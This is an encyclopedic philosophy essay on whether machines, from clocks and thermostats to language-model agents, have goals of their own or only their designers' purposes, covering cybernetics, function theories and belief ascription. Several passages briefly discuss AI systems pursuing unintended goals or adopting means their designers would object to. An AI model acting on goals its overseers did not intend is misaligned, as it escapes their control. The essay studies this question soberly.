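# Whether artificial systems have goals of their own or only their designers' purposes

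## The question and the terms it uses

People routinely describe machines in terms of purpose. They say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees or that a chess program wants to win, and some researchers warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might want things that harm us. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, include the ability to "create and pursue goals" in their characterisation of AI systems, and *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) cites this passage to support describing such systems as agents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists AI systems "pursuing unintended goals" among the emerging risks. Philosophers call the study of goals, ends and functions teleology, and an old dispute within it is whether an artefact, a thing people make for a purpose,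 can have a goal of its own. On one view it cannot, because the goal belongs to whoever designed the device or exists only in an observer's description of it.

A goal, in the widest sense, is an outcome toward which a system's behaviour is directed. Most of the disagreement is about what "directed" requires, and three devices illustrate it.

A spring or battery drives a clock's hands at a steady rate. The person reading the clock wants to know the time, and the clockmaker wanted to sell clocks, but hardly anyone would say that the clock itself wants anything. Writers on feedback noted as early as 1943 that a clock's movement is not directed toward any final condition.

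A thermostat is a harder case. In the old-fashioned kind, a strip of two bonded metals bends as the air warms, because the metals expand at different rates. When the strip bends far enough, it breaks a circuit and turns the heating off. When the room cools, the strip straightens and the heating comes back on. The householder wants to be comfortable, but the thermostat and boiler together could be said to have a goal too, because they keep bringing the room back to one temperature after an open window or a sunny afternoon has disturbed it. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), a short book on functions and ends in nature, counts thermostats as "arguably" goal-directed.

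The third device is a program that learns the board game Go. Its programmers have it play many games, give it a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and run a procedure that makes moves leading to wins more likely. Eventually it may play moves that none of them would have thought of. Whose goal do those moves serve? The technical literature attributes the goal to the program, as a convention for setting up the problem. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter in an AI textbook, describes an agent that must decide what to do "given its goal of maximizing accumulated reward", and a lecture at McGill University pairs a Go-playing agent that may want to maximise wins with an animal that may want to minimise hunger. People in the field question this convention. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it a dogma that all goals are well thought of in terms of reward maximisation. A sceptic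 will also say that winning at Go was the goal of whoever chose the reward.

### Function, goal and purpose

A function is what a thing or a part is for. In Tugby's example, the function of the metal strip in a thermostat is to gauge temperature. A knife's function is to cut, which explains why it is sharp, and it keeps that function even if it never cuts anything. A thing can have a function without pursuing a goal, since a knife lying in a drawer does not steer toward any outcome.

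The same gap shows in a definition that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 and that Tugby discusses. The function of X is Z, on this definition, when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A chair meets both conditions, since people keep making chairs because they are comfortable to sit on. Neither condition requires the chair to do anything to bring sitting about. Tugby prefers a different theory, on which a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of some larger system, but that goal need not be the part's own either. Something can also have a goal without having a function, as when a woman walks up a hill to see the view.

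A designer's purpose is distinct from an object's function, because a designer can fail. Suppose an inventor builds a new kind of can opener that does not open cans. The inventor's purpose is clear, but whether the object has the function of opening cans depends on the theory of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry sets out several. For Karen Neander, the object has that function if the designer believes or hopes it will open cans and selects it for that effect. Ruth Millikan ties an artefact's usual function to a history in which people copied earlier things of the kind because of what they did. A first prototype has no such history, so she adds a rule by which the inventor's intention can supply a function, even to a device that does not work.

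People use objects for purposes that the designers never had. They put dinner plates under potted plants, or stack them to press the water out of tofu, and they hammer in nails with the heel of a shoe. None of these uses requires changing the plate or the shoe.

The goal that a system's behaviour suggests can also differ from its designer's purpose. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a robot that destroys whatever its camera registers as blue. An onlooker would say its goal is to minimise the amount of blue in the world, but its builders may have wanted it to kill cancer cells that a surgeon had marked with blue dye. The robot would also destroy a blue glove, which fits the goal the onlooker inferred but not the builders' purpose.

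More than one party has purposes for a commercial AI system. In *Claude's Constitution*, which states Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish the company from the operators who build products on a model and the users who talk to it, and they discuss how the model should weigh helpfulness to each. They also acknowledge that a model may not behave as the company intends, warning that its behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

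### The projection view as an argument

In this report, the projection view is the claim that a goal ascribed to an artefact is really someone else's. Its designer version, with a conclusion about AI added, is as follows.

1. Whatever looks like a goal in an artefact is there because someone designed it to serve a purpose.
2. A purpose that comes from a designer belongs to the designer.
3. So ascribing the goal to the artefact only restates the designer's purpose.
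4. A thing without goals of its own cannot pursue goals against human interests.
5. So advanced AI cannot pursue goals against human interests.

*Artefacts*, a textbook section on AI and philosophy, attributes the first steps of this argument to followers of John Searle, whose Chinese Room thought experiment describes a person who answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. They hold that machines ultimately do what they do because we created them and designed them to follow our instructions, so any aims or meanings we find in them derive from ours. This would be true even after many generations of computers had built other computers, because the first ones were still our artefacts. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) reports the doubt behind this position as a question: why suppose that a mere artefact, however complicated, could act of its own accord?

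*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the later steps. Heylighen calls AI systems "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others. At best, such a system can form goals subordinate to one that a user has given it. The way it was made gave it no drive to survive or to compete for resources. Developers and users select AI for usefulness, which Heylighen thinks pushes it toward pleasing people, sometimes slavishly. Heylighen concludes that we should not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity.

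Heylighen's argument differs slightly from the numbered one. It traces the goals to users more than to designers, and its underlying reason is biological, since organisms must sustain themselves or die and AI systems need not. On that reasoning, the important fact about a machine is that it is not alive, so a designed organism might still have goals of its own. Step 2 appears to rule this out.

*Artefacts* gives the example of a human being synthesised by chemists, with the same kind of DNA and cells as the rest of us. That person would be an artefact, and would quite possibly have desires and purposes as we do. If so, being an artefact cannot by itself prevent a thing from having goals. The example gives little reason to think that ordinary computers have goals, and the same text later expresses doubt that systems which only receive and transmit symbols have more than a thin version of what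 people have.

The move from step 2 to step 3 also relies on an unstated assumption that a goal cannot belong to two parties at once. When a manager sets a sales target, a keen employee may make it her own while it remains the manager's. A defender of the projection view has to explain why a machine cannot do the same, and an opponent has to explain what making a goal its own would mean for a machine. Step 4 raises a separate issue because it moves from who owns a goal to what a system can do.

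### The observer version

The observer version of the projection view places the goal in the mind of whoever interprets the behaviour, without mentioning designers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, held this view in *Intentions*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He used the name "difference-engines" for mechanisms that act to reduce the gap between the present situation and a described one. He thought it futile to ask whether they really want anything, because the distinction between wanting and not wanting exists only in some observer's mind. We can treat a rolling ball as a passive object pushed by external forces, but we can also predict its path perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine that aims to lower its own energy.

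Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) defend a recent version of this view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system it models. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, is more grudging, describing "the AI has goal x" as useful talk for designers "although probably not truthful".

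Either version can be true without the other. Suppose an archaeologist digs up a bronze instrument and labels it an ornament, when its maker meant it to predict eclipses. The archaeologist is wrong, because the purpose was a fact about the maker and did not depend on anyone's interpretation. Here the designer version could hold while the observer version fails. Minsky's ball is the reverse case. No one designed it to lose energy, so the goal in the description cannot be a designer's purpose.

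Observers can also read into an artefact something its designer never put there. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. Heylighen recounts that many users credited it with understanding and empathy, and that some asked to talk to it in private, which surprised Weizenbaum.

The observer version applies more widely than the designer version, which matters for the conclusion about AI. Rajcic and Søgaard's running example is a mouse looking for cheese, and they raise the same doubts about the mouse as about a language model. If goals always depend on the observer, machines are not special in lacking goals of their own. Reaching step 5 would then take a further argument, because people act against one another's interests whatever the right account of their goals is.

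Some philosophers reject both versions and look inside the system. *Can AI systems have free will?* reports the suggestion that whether an AI system has beliefs, or other lasting states of that kind, is "largely an empirical matter". The answer would then depend on whether something in the machine functions as beliefs do in us.

### How people make a modern AI system

Step 1 depends on the word "designed", which fits some parts of a modern AI system better than others. Engineers choose the data, a measure of success and a neural network, which is a large arrangement of simple calculating units in layers, each layer passing numbers to the next. They do not write the system's behaviour line by line. Every connection in the network has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine the output for a given input. An automatic procedure sets the weights. It runs examples through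 the network, measures the error, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats. In an image network, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones faces, though nobody sets these features by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 experts, describes such features as "automatically discovered" in the data.

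Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "mat", the penalty is about 1.61 if the network gave "mat" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.69 if it gave it 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues text. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* illustrates this by giving two versions of one model the same message, from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The base version continues the message, while the version with further training responds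 like an assistant.

That further training usually begins with curated examples of the behaviour developers want, such as following instructions. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for them, and has its weights adjusted to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The reward can come from people. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* explains that human raters compare outputs and the model learns to produce the responses they prefer. For mathematics or computer code, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as testing whether a program runs correctly. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, encoded in the weights, for choosing actions. The reward normally plays no part after training.

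Users add their own purposes later. Developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser and a memory, and a user then types a goal in ordinary language for the resulting "agent" to pursue. It is therefore easy to identify who is behind the reward and who is behind the request. The weights are harder to attribute, because people chose the process that produced them but not their numerical values. Heylighen sees training as an automated selection for usefulness, which leaves a system with "acquired preferences" that serve its designers or users. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), however, argues that artefacts have no intrinsic principle that limits them to their makers' intended functions, so a learned policy may adopt means that its designers would regard as a problem.

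## Goals as feedback, and why a thermostat differs from a clock

The remark that a clock's movement has no final condition comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay that tried to make purpose a respectable subject for science. It was written by Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer. Wiener and Bigelow had worked together on a wartime device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to the idea that purposeful systems act to minimise the gap between the present state and an intended one. If this is what purpose is, some machines have it, and we can find out which ones by watching what they do, without asking what their designers intended.

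### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. They consider only the object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure, so that one analysis can cover both cats and torpedoes. They then divide behaviour four times.

The first division is between active and passive behaviour. Behaviour is active when the object supplies the energy for what it does, even if it stored that energy earlier. It is passive when the energy comes directly from outside, as with a thrown stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as when a bird soars on air currents.

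"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, and the phrase also seems to invite the observer version of the projection view. The paper's defence starts with a man who decides to drink some water. He selects a purpose, getting the glass to his mouth, and the muscle contractions follow without his choosing them. The paper treats his purpose as a physiological fact that doesn't depend on an onlooker's interpretation.

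They reject the idea that all machines are purposeful. People design a roulette wheel precisely for purposelessness. A clock has a designer with a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed toward any specific final condition. People may use a gun for a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not intrinsic to the gun's performance, because the same gun can fire at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful". All four devices have designers, and at least three serve somebody's purpose, so neither fact can explain the torpedo's special status.

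The third division in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is between purposeful behaviour that uses feedback and purposeful behaviour that does not. In negative feedback, an object's present distance from a goal controls what it does next. A homing torpedo that has drifted to the left of a ship receives a signal that turns it to the right. Other purposeful behaviour has no such correction. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly for new information about the fly to change the strike, and an engineer can aim a machine at a lamp even if the machine cannot detect light. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour under feedback control. The paper is not entirely consistent, since it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Perhaps this means that the frog had to see the fly at least before it struck.

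Feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and finally miss the light. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests, based on this similarity, that the cerebellum may control the same kind of feedback in people.

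The last division separates predictive from non-predictive feedback. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both stone and target. This division ranks goal-directed behaviour by sophistication and does not affect whether the behaviour has a goal.

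The feedback account also answers an old objection to teleology, which had a bad name largely because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. A torpedo turns because of its current error, so the explanation doesn't require the later explosion to cause the turn.

### A timer, a thermostat and an open window

The 1943 paper does not discuss thermostats, but its reasoning applies to them. Take two identical rooms on a day when it is 5 degrees outside. Each has a heater that would warm the room by 9 degrees an hour if no heat escaped. Heat does escape, and faster when the room is much warmer than the street:

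change in temperature per hour = heating − *k* × (inside temperature − outside temperature)

The heating term is 9 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. With the window shut, *k* is 0.2.

In the first room, a timer runs the heater for 20 minutes in every hour, which adds an average of 3 degrees an hour. At 20 degrees, the room is 15 degrees warmer than the street and loses 0.2 × 15 = 3 degrees an hour, so the temperature stays around 20. In the second room, a thermostat set to 20 turns the heater on at 19 and off at 21. Near 20 degrees, the room gains 6 degrees an hour with the heater on and loses 3 with it off, so it takes about 20 minutes to climb from 19 to 21 and about 40 minutes to fall back. The thermostat's heater also runs for 20 minutes in the hour, and the two rooms' temperature records would look the same.

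Opening a window doubles *k* to 0.4, and opening it wide doubles it again to 0.8. Once the rooms have settled, they behave as follows.

| Conditions | Room with timer | Room with thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Window shut, 5° outside | Heater on 20 minutes an hour; averages 20° | Heater on 20 minutes an hour; stays at 19–21° |
| Window open, 5° outside | Heater on 20 minutes an hour; averages 12.5° | Heater on 40 minutes an hour; stays at 19–21° |
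| Window wide open, 5° outside | Heater on 20 minutes an hour; averages about 9° | Heater on all the time; stuck at about 16° |
| Window shut, 15° outside | Heater on 20 minutes an hour; averages 30° | Heater on about 7 minutes an hour; stays at 19–21° |

The heater on the timer does the same thing in every row. It is a clock with a heating element, and its owner's wish for a comfortable room has no effect on what it does when the weather changes. The heater with the thermostat does whatever brings the room back to 20 degrees, and in the third row it keeps heating even though it cannot reach that temperature. The owners of the two rooms want the same thing, and the two manufacturers may well have had the same purpose. So describing the thermostat as directed toward 20 degrees must mean more than that somebody wanted 20 degrees, since that is equally true of the timer.

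Feedback doesn't take much machinery. *The Road to Wanting*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes a thermostat that starts a heater at 70°F and an air conditioner at 74°F. The thermostat needs no numerical record of the temperature, and the essay calls its behaviour "a little bit like" wanting.

Suppose a factory mounts the metal strip slightly askew, so that with the dial at 20, the thermostat turns the heater on at 24 and off at 26. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and holds the room at about 25. On the feedback account, the thermostat's goal is 25 degrees, since that is the state its corrections produce and maintain. The designer meant the thermostat to hold whatever temperature the dial shows, which is 20 here, and the householder also wants 20. Since nobody wanted 25, the claim that the device is directed toward 25 degrees cannot be a restatement of anyone's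 purpose. An estimate of the heating bill should also be based on 25 degrees rather than 20.

A defender of the designer version can correctly point out that only the designer's purpose makes 25 the *wrong* temperature. But this point concerns the thermostat's function. A thermostat designed to hold a room at 20 can still steer it to 25, just as the inventor's can opener was designed to open cans but didn't.

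### Marbles, pendulums and searches

Later writers turned the feedback idea into two tests of behaviour, which Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to whatever threatens to keep it from that state. Mammals' bodies, for example, keep their blood at about 90% water. When the proportion rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. *Mind Everywhere*, which sets out a framework for goal-directedness in biology, still requires only persistence and plasticity for the lowest forms of intelligence.

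However, a marble in a bowl also passes both tests. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and if someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back. A pendulum passes too, as does the room with the timer if the disturbance is brief. If a gust of cold air cools that room to 15 degrees and someone then shuts the window, the cooler room loses less heat than before, so the timer's constant output slowly brings it back toward 20, making up nearly two thirds of the difference in five hours. Nagel conceded that without some further condition the tests would apply to "well nigh all processes".

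Minsky's rolling ball raises the same difficulty, because we can describe it as aiming to reduce its own energy. In *Intentions*, Minsky says that having a goal requires both persistence and an image or description of the wanted state somewhere in the system. Builder, a block-stacking program in the book, rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down, but we would have to check that it contains something like a description of a tower before agreeing that it wants one. The ball contains no description of the bottom of the slope. A thermostat meets the requirement only in a limited sense. Its dial sets how far the strip must bend before the circuit breaks, and that setting represents 20 degrees in roughly the way a line on a measuring jug represents a pint.

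The 1943 scheme excludes the marble in another way, at its first division, between active and passive behaviour. The marble's behaviour is passive because the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it up the side. But the scheme's own examples of passive behaviour include a soaring bird. A hawk that circles on rising air while it looks for a rabbit would then have no purpose in its flight. That is hard to believe, so the source of the energy cannot be the important difference.

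Nagel and others looked for an extra condition that would count kidneys as goal-directed but exclude the marble. Bedau answers three of the candidates, each with a pendulum that meets the condition but has no goal. The first condition is that at least two independent variables govern the system, which is true of a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. The second is that there are two independent restoring forces, which is true of a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. The third is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction is complicated and indirect. Bedau's example is a set of coupled pendulums on rubber bands whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Since these pendulums have no goals either, the marble's simplicity does not explain why it lacks one.

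Nagel's most promising condition is that the system itself, and not just the laws of nature, must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets this condition too, because the marble no longer returns to the bottom if the bowl is shattered.

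This reply overlooks the separate connection through which the engine's speed affects its supply of steam. Unhitching the governor removes only that connection and leaves the engine and governor sound. An engineer could also connect the parts the wrong way round, so that a fast engine got more steam, just as an electrician could wire a thermostat to heat a room that was already warm. The bowl has no such connection to cut or reverse, because the marble's displacement itself produces the force that returns it. The room with the timer has none either, since nothing carries information about the room's temperature to the heater. So feedback does distinguish the thermostat from the marble, but we have to look inside the system to see it, and the 1943 paper had officially set internal structure aside. Bedau thinks that accounts based on internal feedback loops face a similar problem, but the pendulums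 do not show this, because none of them contains a separate connection of this kind.

Requiring feedback for a goal can also be too strict. The requirement does allow for goals that are never reached. The thermostat in the room with the window wide open never gets the room to 20 degrees, yet the room's temperature keeps the heater running. Tugby makes the general point that explaining something by its end does not imply that the end ever comes about. A search for something that does not exist is harder to explain. In the 1943 paper, a goal involves a correlation with another object, and "some signals from the goal" must reach the searcher. A woman looking through her attic for a will that her father burned years ago receives no signals from it, because it no longer exists.

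Machines can be in the same position. A computer can be programmed to try pairs of positive whole numbers, *p* and *q*, until it finds a pair for which *p*² = 2*q*². No such pair exists, because the square root of 2 is not a fraction. The computer will search forever without getting any closer, and there is no gap for it to shrink. Yet what it is searching for is definite, because the program contains a test that would end the search if any pair passed. Minsky's second ingredient handles this case better than feedback does, because a description can describe something that does not exist. But it raises the question of what makes part of a machine a description of one thing and not another.

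### Taylor's criticism

*Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), by the philosopher Richard Taylor, argues that the 1943 project failed at nearly every step. Some of Taylor's objections are about definitions. He objects that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a static object behaves whenever the things around it move, and that the 1943 paper never explains the "correlation" that is supposed to make something a goal. His more serious objection is that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

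The definition of negative feedback helps explain that complaint. An object is under negative feedback if its margin of error, relative to a goal, controls its behaviour. We must already know the goal to apply this definition, so we cannot use it to explain what a goal is. Taylor paraphrases the definition without the word "goal", saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. But this version does not specify which state is the goal.

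Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), replied that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their paper. Their best-known example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It would make no difference to the man, but the example assumes that we already know the car's goal, which was the point in dispute. In his rejoinder, Taylor proposed that purposive behaviour needs a desire for some outcome and a belief, possibly an unconscious one, that the behaviour will help achieve it. On that view, a mechanical car has a purpose only if it has beliefs and desires. This condition might not exclude even a thermostat,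 since the computer scientist John McCarthy later argued that thermostats have beliefs.

Taylor can be partly answered without attributing beliefs to the system. An engineer can disturb the system in various ways and find the state at which its corrections change direction. For the miscalibrated thermostat, that state is 25 degrees, even though nobody involved intended that temperature.

The answer is only partial because the result of the experiment can be described in more than one way. If a warm lamp is put next to a working thermostat set to 20, the metal strip stays warm while the room goes cold. The goal could be the temperature of the room or only that of the strip, and we say "the room" because people care about the room. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalizes this point. On the account it examines, a thermostat is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions,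 has a goal, and adapts its outputs to pursue that goal. The paper argues that whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends on the reference frame we choose, since we can draw its boundary or understand its goal in several ways. That part of the observer version looks right, but the choice has limits. Under either description, a change in temperature alters what the thermostat's heater does, and no redescription will make the heater on the timer respond to temperature.

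### Whether a goal must be good for something

Bedau also concludes from the pendulums that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If a creature had a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, and kept its balance as long as the object stayed at the bottom, the object's behaviour would be good for the creature, and the object and organ would be part of a goal-directed system. The same would be true if people put a marble and bowl on a table to check whether the surface is stable, even though the marble would roll exactly as it did before. A solar system with many planets and moons is large and complicated but has no goal, so size and complexity are not enough by themselves.

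On this view, something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but the water is not good for it, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. The proposal therefore differs from the observer version, which Bedau rejects, arguing that undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that caring where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal.

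Bedau counts a steam engine with a governor as goal-directed, but the benefit goes to the people who use the engine. A thermostat likewise benefits the householder and has no interests itself. Its goal-direction would then depend on someone else's benefit. This brings the proposal close to the projection view for machines, which is in turn close to the view that only organisms have goals of their own.

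The miscalibrated thermostat is a problem for this proposal. Nobody benefits from a room at 25 degrees. Bedau allows in a note that a system need not be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be, but here the intended temperature was 20. So either the thermostat aims at 20 and always misses, or it has no goal. Bedau, who objects that purely behavioural tests assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system, would probably prefer the first description. But neither would lead anyone to expect the thermostat to keep the room at 25 degrees when someone opens a window. Value seems to matter for whether a system is working well or badly, but it is much less clear why it should matter for what the system steers toward.

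### Thermostats and language models

The psychologist Michael Tomasello is a prominent modern supporter of the feedback account. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the circumstances, and monitor how well they are doing. He traces goal-directed agency of this kind to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals, rational agency to early apes, and shared agency to early humans. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that people who want more human-like AI could learn from this sequence.

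According to a summary of the 2025 paper in Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, Tomasello concludes that a thermostat is a simple goal-directed agent and a large language model is not. The thermostat has a target temperature, senses the current one, compares the two and acts to reduce the difference. The language model responds to a prompt with whatever its training has made likely, then waits for the next one. Its greater sophistication doesn't make it a goal-directed agent, because it lacks a loop from action back to perception.

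In Russell and Norvig's classification, as *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports it, a thermostat is instead the standard example of a simple reflex agent, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it senses now. That sounds much like the stimulus-driven behaviour that is supposed to disqualify language models. This description and the feedback description are both accurate. The thermostat alone only switches a circuit when a strip bends, but it is part of a feedback loop because the heater warms the room and the room warms the strip.

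If so, the contrast with language models depends on how people connect them. A model that answers one question has no feedback loop. But suppose a developer lets the model edit a program and run its tests, and asks it to make all the tests pass. The model makes a change and runs the tests. If three still fail, it changes something else, and it stops when none do. This is negative feedback with a target of zero failures. According to Orange Pill Wiki, Tomasello concedes that future systems able to perceive and act in virtual environments might have goal-directed agency, and coding agents of this kind already seem to meet that description. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats AI agents as parts of closed feedback loops, and its equations include a term for the current goal, which can change while the system runs.

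In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, including goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, rather than give a single verdict on what counts as an agent. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when the floor gets dusty scores low on most of them. But they see little reason to deny that it is a limited kind of agent, unlike a speck of dust that a draught blows along the same path.

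The feedback account doesn't explain where the target comes from. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits the 1943 paper with showing that goal-directedness can be a structural property, but observes that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour only once a target is active. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because somebody set the dial to 20. Chai and Railton note that the people operating most present AI agents likewise supply the final goal, leaving the system free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

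## Goals as the explanation that best predicts behaviour

The feedback loop in a thermostat is easy to trace, but few people could take a large computer program apart and point to its goal. An alternative is to ask whether describing a system in terms of goals and beliefs predicts its behaviour better than any other description we can manage. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who credited thermostats with beliefs, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea in the 1970s. It works well for searches for things that do not exist. A woman searching an attic for a will that her father burned receives no signals from it, but her wish to find it and her belief that it is there explain why she opens the next trunk.

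### McCarthy's rules for ascribing beliefs and goals

McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. An ascription can therefore be legitimate but almost useless. McCarthy adds that such ascriptions are perhaps never logically required, even for people.

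Someone with the complete text of a program could in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gives practical reasons for mentioning them anyway. We usually cannot observe the program's current state, a simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would prove a general statement about how the program behaves. Mental descriptions also help with repairs. His example is a time-sharing system, which rations one computer among many users. If it refuses to run someone's job, an engineer can ask whether it believes that the user's quota has run out or that the job needs an unavailable resource. The engineer can often test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works inside.

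McCarthy doesn't define belief directly. He imagines a complete table, written *B*(*s*, *p*), that lists for every state *s* of the machine which sentences *p* it believes in that state. He then gives criteria for judging the whole table:

- The beliefs include the more obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They change in a reasonable way, through inference, observation or incoming messages, and not too fast.
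- They are as consistent as possible.
- Some of them express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we are also ascribing to it a goal that involves lying.
- Some may be about the machine itself, such as a belief that it does not know how to do something.
- The table contains as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour and the internal changes.

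The last criterion prevents the method from attributing minds to everything. If table *B*₁ contains only some of the beliefs in *B*₂ but explains everything *B*₂ explains, we should prefer *B*₁. For example, we could always predict a stone's behaviour by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still will achieve this. But the stone does nothing and its state does not change, so an empty table explains it equally well, and under McCarthy's rule we attribute no beliefs or goals to it.

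McCarthy's rule is less decisive about the marble in the bowl, which does move. The argument against attributing a goal to the marble is that elementary mechanics already predicts its path. But this argument compares a mental description with a physical one, and McCarthy's rule compares mental descriptions only with each other.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. These beliefs do well on the criteria for ascribing beliefs because they are consistent, come from observation, and lead to actions that serve the goal.

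McCarthy chose the thermostat partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to talk about machines having beliefs. He admits that nobody needs such talk to understand thermostats, and he calls its benefit "modest". It does allow the same three beliefs to be ascribed to all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in many different ways. Complexity does not determine whether a machine can be described this way. McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, although cars are more complex than thermostats.

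He also doubts that radically different tables will fit a system equally well. He compares the problem to breaking a code. Codebreakers cannot prove that a solution is unique, but they almost never find two, except when the coded message is very short.

A thermostat's behaviour is too simple to single out one goal. The miscalibrated thermostat holds a room at 25 degrees when its dial is at 20. We could say that it wants 25 degrees and judges the temperature correctly, or that it wants 20 and always believes the room is five degrees colder than it is. Both descriptions predict that the heater will come on at 24 and go off at 26, even if someone opens a window. The feedback account gave its goal as 25. McCarthy's criteria point toward 20, because he prefers a description that fits a family of machines to one that fits a single machine, and "it wants whatever the dial shows" fits every thermostat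 of that model.

This difficulty is general because behaviour depends on both beliefs and goals. We can often change the goal we ascribe to a system, adjust the beliefs to compensate, and predict the same actions. A system that does more gives us more evidence for choosing between such explanations. If the faulty thermostat had a room temperature display that showed 20 degrees when the room was at 25, that would be a reason to ascribe a false belief about the temperature.

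### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compares mental descriptions with other kinds. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that someone playing against a chess computer could use to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player would predict the machine's move from its exact physical state and the laws of nature, following the electricity from the keyboard through every component to the printed output. This would work in principle, but there would be too many variables for anyone to track. The physical stance is useful mainly for breakdowns. For example, a person who sees that the computer is not plugged in can predict that nothing will happen.

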